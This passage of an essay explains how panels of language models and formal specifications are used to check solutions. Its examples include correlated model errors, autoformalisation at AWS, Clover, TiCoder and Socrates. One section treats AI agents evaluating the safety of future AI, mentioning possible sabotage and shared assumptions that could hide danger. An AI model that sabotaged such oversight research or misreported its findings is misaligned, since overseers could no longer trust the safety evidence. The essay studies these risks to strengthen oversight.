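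The models in those studies are now old, but an October 2026 benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, suggests that newer ones have the same problem. It reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

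At least one of the fifteen models gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions. So on about 14 per cent of questions, some model had the right answer but the vote didn't produce it. A user who investigated every disagreement would see those right answers, but would also have to investigate many disagreements in which the vote was correct.

All these measurements concern mistakes that an answer key can reveal. They show that q varies from fault to fault and that models tend to miss the same faults, so a panel of language models will approach its floor more slowly than the simple formula predicts, and the floor itself may be higher. They give no estimate of m, which researchers could measure only by finding answers that matched the key but weren't what the person wanted.

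### When AI agents assess the next AI

Correlated mistakes could be especially harmful in alignment research. Leike and others hope to hand much of this work to AI systems, which would run experiments and help people decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. Even if none of those systems tries to sabotage the research, they could produce a lot of evidence that is wrong in the same direction.

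Suppose a new AI is dangerous, and ten experiments each have a 30 per cent chance of missing the danger. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. There is a 5 per cent chance that the theory is false, and if it is, every experiment will miss the danger. The chance that all ten miss it is now about 5 per cent. Each report might accurately describe what its experiment found and even mention the theory, but it would be a mistake to count the ten reports as separate pieces of evidence.

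People make this mistake too, and human researchers also share methods and assumptions. But AI agents may share more, since copies of one model have the same training and parameters. If that training rewarded work that people approved of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents can also produce far more research than a human team, which makes it harder to work out which results depend on the same assumption.

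A human reviewer could ask the agents to list their assumptions and then test the most important ones separately. This would help with assumptions that somebody recognises, but less with a gap between what the experiments measure and what people want to know. Researchers usually can't test directly whether a powerful system would cause a disaster, so they measure something related, such as whether it answers questions honestly in a controlled setting. If every agent accepts that measurement as the standard of safety, it plays the same role as the twenty-one conditions for the drug.

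Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes because later experiments exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after experiments failed to detect it and a better theory appeared. The mistake did little harm while it lasted. If people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing the AI.

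## Reviewers who work from different specifications

Suppose that instead of S, the user gives each reviewer the informal request behind it: "Find a drug that lowers blood pressure and that people can safely take for years." A reviewer who knows that the compound damages the retina can object, and the objection would be a correct answer to the user's question. The mismatch between S and the request has become an ordinary mistake, which one reviewer may notice even if the others miss it.

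But the reviewers now have to interpret the request. Lahiri gives the example of asking for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given (1, 2, 3, 2, 4), one program might keep a single copy of each number and return (1, 2, 3, 4). Another might drop every number that appears more than once and return (1, 3, 4). Both readings are reasonable, and the words "safely" and "for years" leave much more room for disagreement. Reviewers will therefore object to some good solutions as well as bad ones, and only the user can say who is right.

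The reviewers could write their own specifications and compare them, attack the user's specification, or pick out cases for the user to decide. These methods work well together, but they fail in different ways.

### Comparing separately written specifications

Each reviewer translates the request into a formal specification without seeing S or the other reviewers' versions. When a machine does this, it is called autoformalisation. A solver then looks for a case that one version accepts and another rejects. The user decides whether that case should be accepted, and the reviewers drop or repair any version that got it wrong.

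For the two sorting specifications compared earlier, the solver could offer the empty list, which only the laxer specification accepts. For the drug, one reviewer might write the original twenty-one conditions and another might rule out lasting damage to any organ within five years. A compound that meets all twenty-one conditions but causes lasting damage to the retina in the third year would pass the first specification and fail the second. The user had never thought about retinas, but can easily say whether that compound is acceptable.

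Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, describe a method of this kind that they developed for rules about cloud computing at Amazon Web Services (AWS). A language model writes ten candidate formulas for a rule stated in English, and a solver arranges them from strict to lax. The method looks for two formulas, A and B, that bracket the intention:

A ⊆ I ⊆ B.

Anything that passes A is acceptable, and anything that fails B is unacceptable. Cases that pass B but fail A are still in doubt, and a formula describes exactly those cases.

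To find A, the method starts with the strictest candidates and moves towards laxer ones. At each step, the language model judges only whether the extra cases that the laxer formula would let in all satisfy the English rule. If it wrongly refuses a step, the result is stricter than necessary but still safe. Only a wrongly accepted step can let in something the user doesn't want.

One rule required logging for all "methods", the kinds of request that a web service accepts. Four of the ten candidates accepted a service with no methods, since a claim about all of them is automatically true when there are none. Three candidates required at least one method. A vote would have picked the more lenient reading, but AWS counts a service with no logging as a violation. The technique picked the stricter reading and reduced the dispute to whether a service with no methods should pass.

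Acar and Goldweber tried the method on 64 rules. For 44, all the candidates were logically equivalent. For the other 20, an expert compared each choice with how AWS behaved. The method never chose a formula that let through a violation, though two of its choices were stricter than necessary. Picking the most common candidate instead let through violations in five cases.

These results depend on the language model refusing the steps it should. To measure this, the researchers had a solver re-examine the 30 steps the model had accepted, taking the expert's formula as the meaning of each rule. The model was right on 22 and wrong on one. The solver couldn't decide the other seven because they depended on facts nobody had formalised, such as which Amazon servers use a certain type of hardware. In the case it got wrong, the model had looked at two functions one at a time and missed that the second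 broke the rule, but this didn't affect the final choice.

One error in 23 decided steps is a rate of about 4 per cent, but with so few steps the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19 per cent, by the same 95 per cent standard as in the earlier audits. If all seven undecided steps were also wrong, the model would have made eight errors in 30.

A larger study of 152 rules did find three choices that were too lax. Two of them accepted "enabled" as a setting for turning on encryption, but AWS recognises only "ENABLED". The model's reasoning was that the rule didn't specify capital letters. There may have been more such errors, because people inspected only the choices that a model had flagged. For another ten rules, none of the candidates was strict enough, and the software returned one anyway instead of reporting failure.

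Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote the candidates and judged the steps, so the two roles "can share a misreading", as Acar and Goldweber acknowledge. The 44 unanimous rules are subject to this risk, because ten equivalent formulas give the user nothing to decide, even if they all have the same omission.

### Comparing the request, the specification and the solution

Reviewers can also include the solution in the comparison. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks a program against its English description and its annotations, which are formal statements of what the program should do. For an oracle's user, the program would be the solution, the description would be the request, and the annotations would be S.

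A verifier first checks that the program satisfies the annotations. GPT-4 then reconstructs one item from another, for example by writing new annotations from the description alone, and software checks whether the new version is equivalent to the original. A program has to pass the verifier and all five of these reconstruction checks.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook programs and 240 altered versions, four for each program. Clover rejected all 240 altered versions and accepted 45 of the 60 originals, or 52 when each check had ten attempts. One set of alterations weakened the annotations so that they required too little, and another weakened the English description as well. The program stayed correct in both sets. The table shows how many altered versions, out of 60, each of four reconstructions rejected on a single attempt.

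| What GPT-4 reconstructed | Annotations weakened | Annotations and description weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations from the description | 60 | 44 |
| Program from the annotations | 26 | 26 |
| Program from the description | 11 | 31 |
| Description from the program | 0 | 51 |

When only the annotations were weak, writing a new specification from the English exposed all of them. Writing a program from the weak annotations exposed fewer than half, presumably because GPT-4 often guessed the intended purpose and wrote a good program anyway.

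When the description was weak too, the most effective check was to write a new description from the program and compare it with the original. This worked because the program still did everything it should. An oracle's user can't count on that, because the solution may exploit what the description omits. Sun and colleagues point out that Clover can't detect the error if the description, annotations and program all miss the same edge case.

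### Attacking the specification

A reviewer who writes a new specification may leave out the eyes simply by not thinking of them. The user could instead tell reviewers to look for omissions in S. Each reviewer has to find a solution y that passes S and that the user would reject:

S(y) is true and I(y) is false.

This is how one participant in the capture-the-flag experiments read a specification, by imagining a robot that wanted to get caught.

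For the blood-pressure drug, the attacker can describe trial results and what happens to patients afterwards, without having to invent a real molecule. Suppose one attacker describes a compound that lowers pressure by 12 points, keeps all twenty side effects within their limits, and slowly builds up in the retina until patients begin to lose their sight in the third year. A verifier confirms that the trial results meet all twenty-one conditions. The user confirms that they would reject the drug, then adds regular eye examinations over five years to S.

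The attackers then test the new specification. They might describe a drug that harms unborn children, one that is dangerous with a common painkiller, and one that patients must inject every two hours. The user can add conditions to rule these out before asking the oracle for a compound. Some attacks will be far-fetched, such as a drug that makes patients glow in the dark, so it helps to ask the attackers for a precedent. For retinal damage, an attacker could cite hydroxychloroquine.

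Acar and Goldweber mention IronSpec, a 2024 tool that tests specifications by making small changes to them. Like the mechanical alterations used to score completeness, these changes are unlikely to add any mention of the eyes.

Most of the facts an attacker needs about the user are true of nearly everyone. People don't want to go blind, and a model trained on ordinary text will have learned that. But some attacks depend on facts about the particular user. If the drug is for airline pilots, even mild drowsiness could rule it out. If the clinics have no refrigerators, a drug that spoils at room temperature is useless. An attacker can't guess all of this, so the user should describe the patients and clinics as well as the disease.

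The attacker also has to judge trade-offs. A slight change in colour vision might be acceptable in a drug that prevents many strokes, but not if an older drug works just as well without it. The attacker only needs to suspect that the user might object, because the user decides. If each suspicion takes five minutes to review, the user can review 200 of them in about 17 hours.

If attackers were rewarded only when the verifier confirms that y passes S and the user rejects y, that would discourage the invented quotations that appeared in debate training. But the user can't infer much when the attacks stop succeeding, because attacks aren't a random sample of the solutions that S permits. Fifty failed attacks in a row don't put an upper bound on how many bad solutions remain.

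### Asking the user about selected cases

The user's time is limited, so it matters which cases they see. TiCoder, the system that asks programmers about inputs on which candidate programs disagree, has a simple rule for choosing. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, score each possible test by how evenly it divides the candidates:

score = smaller group ÷ larger group,

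where one group passes the test and the other fails it. With 32 candidates, a test that 16 of them pass scores 1, and the user's answer will eliminate half of them either way. A test that 31 pass scores only 1/31, and will probably eliminate just one.

In one example, a user requests a program that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder prompts the user to say whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. The request allows either answer, but the user wanted exactly two sequences, so the answer is no.

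If every question splits the candidates in half, five answers narrow 32 candidates to one. But a wrong answer eliminates the program the user wanted. Someone who answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of getting all five right.

TiCoder helped the 15 programmers in the earlier study judge code more accurately, and they reported less mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a much larger simulation with four language models. Within five questions, the chance that the top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. But a reference program answered the questions in place of a user, so the simulation did not include misunderstandings.

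People may find it easier to choose between descriptions than to work out the correct output for an example. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a system that asks multiple-choice questions. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own, and gives one edited photograph as an example. If she is the only blonde person in it and the only one smiling, a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling would also fit the example. Socrates describes an imaginary photograph in which these features belong to different people and asks which faces should stay clear.

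Socrates is designed to ask questions whose answers divide the candidate programs evenly. If a question has four equally common answers, the user's choice eliminates three quarters of the candidates, so two questions are enough to narrow 16 candidates to one. Barnaby and colleagues report that users answered these questions 38 per cent more accurately than questions from earlier methods. Socrates found the intended program on every task in their tests, while earlier methods failed on up to 36 per cent of tasks.

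That perfect score depends on the intended program being among the candidates. Like TiCoder, Socrates won't generate a question about a requirement that every candidate leaves out. The question about Alice's photograph includes "none of the above", which lets a user report that something is missing, but only if the case shown involves the missing requirement. Attackers could help by adding candidates that differ from S in ways its author didn't consider.

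Users can also supply examples before anyone asks. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a system of the same name that builds a formal specification piece by piece and checks each piece against the user's examples. In one programming problem, the task is to choose where to place a bomb on a grid. An example with a single cell gives its position as (1, 1), so a specification that numbers cells from zero fails the check. On benchmarks of such problems, Expecto wrote 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as methods that wrote the whole specification at once. The examples came with the problems, though, and a user with a new request has to think of useful ones.

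### The chance that every reviewer misreads the request

The earlier formula for the risk after n approvals assumed that reviewers would always approve a mismatch. Reviewers who work from the request have some chance of catching it. As before, let m be the chance that a proposed solution is a mismatch. Let c be the chance that all the reviewers misread the request in the same way and so can't see the problem. If they don't, each reviewer independently misses it with probability r. The chance that a solution is a mismatch and nobody notices is

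m[c + (1 − c)rⁿ].

With m = 0.05, c = 0.3 and r = 0.4 (again invented figures), three reviewers reduce this chance to 1.7 per cent, whereas with a shared specification it would stay at 5 per cent. The common misreading accounts for 1.5 of the 1.7 percentage points.

| Reviewers | Unnoticed mismatches, shared S | Unnoticed mismatches, informal request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.7% |
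| 10 | 5% | 1.5% |

Once there are three reviewers, making them more careful helps little. Halving r to 0.2 lowers the share they miss from 1.7 to 1.5 per cent, while halving c to 0.15 lowers it to 1.0 per cent. If c were 0.6, three reviewers would still miss 3.1 per cent.

The risk that an approved solution is bad also falls. In the earlier example, it was 6.8 per cent after three approvals and could never drop below 6.2 per cent. If the same reviewers also check solutions against the request, the risk is 2.9 per cent after three approvals and can never drop below 1.9 per cent.

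These figures assume that the user acts on every valid objection. If the user recognises only 84 per cent of them, the figure for three reviewers rises from 1.7 to 2.2 per cent. If the user recognises only 40 per cent, it rises to 3.7 per cent, which removes most of the benefit.

### Can reviewers know what the user meant?

The request may leave out the same requirement as S, because a user who never thought about eyes won't mention them in English either. The omission matters less when the requirement is common knowledge, since a capable reviewer, like a pharmacist, shouldn't need written instructions to avoid blinding people. It matters more for the pilots and the refrigerators, which reviewers can learn about only from the user.

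Even if all the reviewers understand that the user wants patients to keep their sight, they may have no evidence that this compound threatens it. An independently written specification helps if it requires a longer trial with eye examinations, because that trial can produce evidence that S didn't require. If the harm takes thirty years to appear, none of these methods will detect it in time.

Another worry is that c may be high because language models learn from similar data. The measured agreement between models' wrong answers makes this plausible, although choosing the same wrong option in a test isn't the same as misreading a request. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, review 83 studies of how language models judge software. They rank a separately developed program as the most independent standard of comparison, then agreement among existing programs, then agreement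 among programs that one model wrote. They argue for this ranking conceptually and didn't measure error rates for it.

By that reasoning, three copies of one model are a poor panel even if each writes its specification from scratch. The user could ask an eye specialist to write one specification, derive another from a drug regulator's guidelines, and have a model write the third from patients' complaints about older drugs. Because these sources differ, this should lower c, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt.

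The user could also estimate how often all three reviewers fail together from old cases, such as drugs that passed their trials and later proved harmful. If all three missed the harm in 17 out of 50 cases, the part of the formula in square brackets would be about 0.34, which is close to the invented figures. However, accounts of the best-known cases are probably in the models' training data, so the test would make the models look better than they are.

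Finally, if a reviewer understands the user's intention well enough to find flaws in S, the user might not need S. They could ask for a drug they would be happy with and let the reviewer judge the proposed drug. This is often sensible for requests where mistakes do little harm, and people already use chatbots this way.

But a reviewer can be good at raising doubts without being good enough to make the final decision. It can expose a gap in S by finding one case that the user rejects, but to replace S it has to judge every solution that a powerful search might find, including those that look good only because of the reviewer's own mistakes.

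Acar and Goldweber tested something close to this replacement. They removed the ordering of formulas and asked the same language model directly whether each candidate captured a safe reading of the rule. For five of the 20 disputed rules, the model let through violations, and for six it rejected every candidate. With the ordering, it had let through no violations. The ordering helped because the model had to judge only the difference between two formulas at each step.

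People can also cite S when they disagree with a verdict. Mughal and Bilal found that just over half of the systems they reviewed reached verdicts without any specification, which leaves less to refer to when somebody challenges the result. If a reviewer rejects a drug because it thinks the user would dislike the drug, the manufacturer has little to act on. If the user agrees and adds a limit on retinal damage to S, the manufacturer can test the next compound against that limit.
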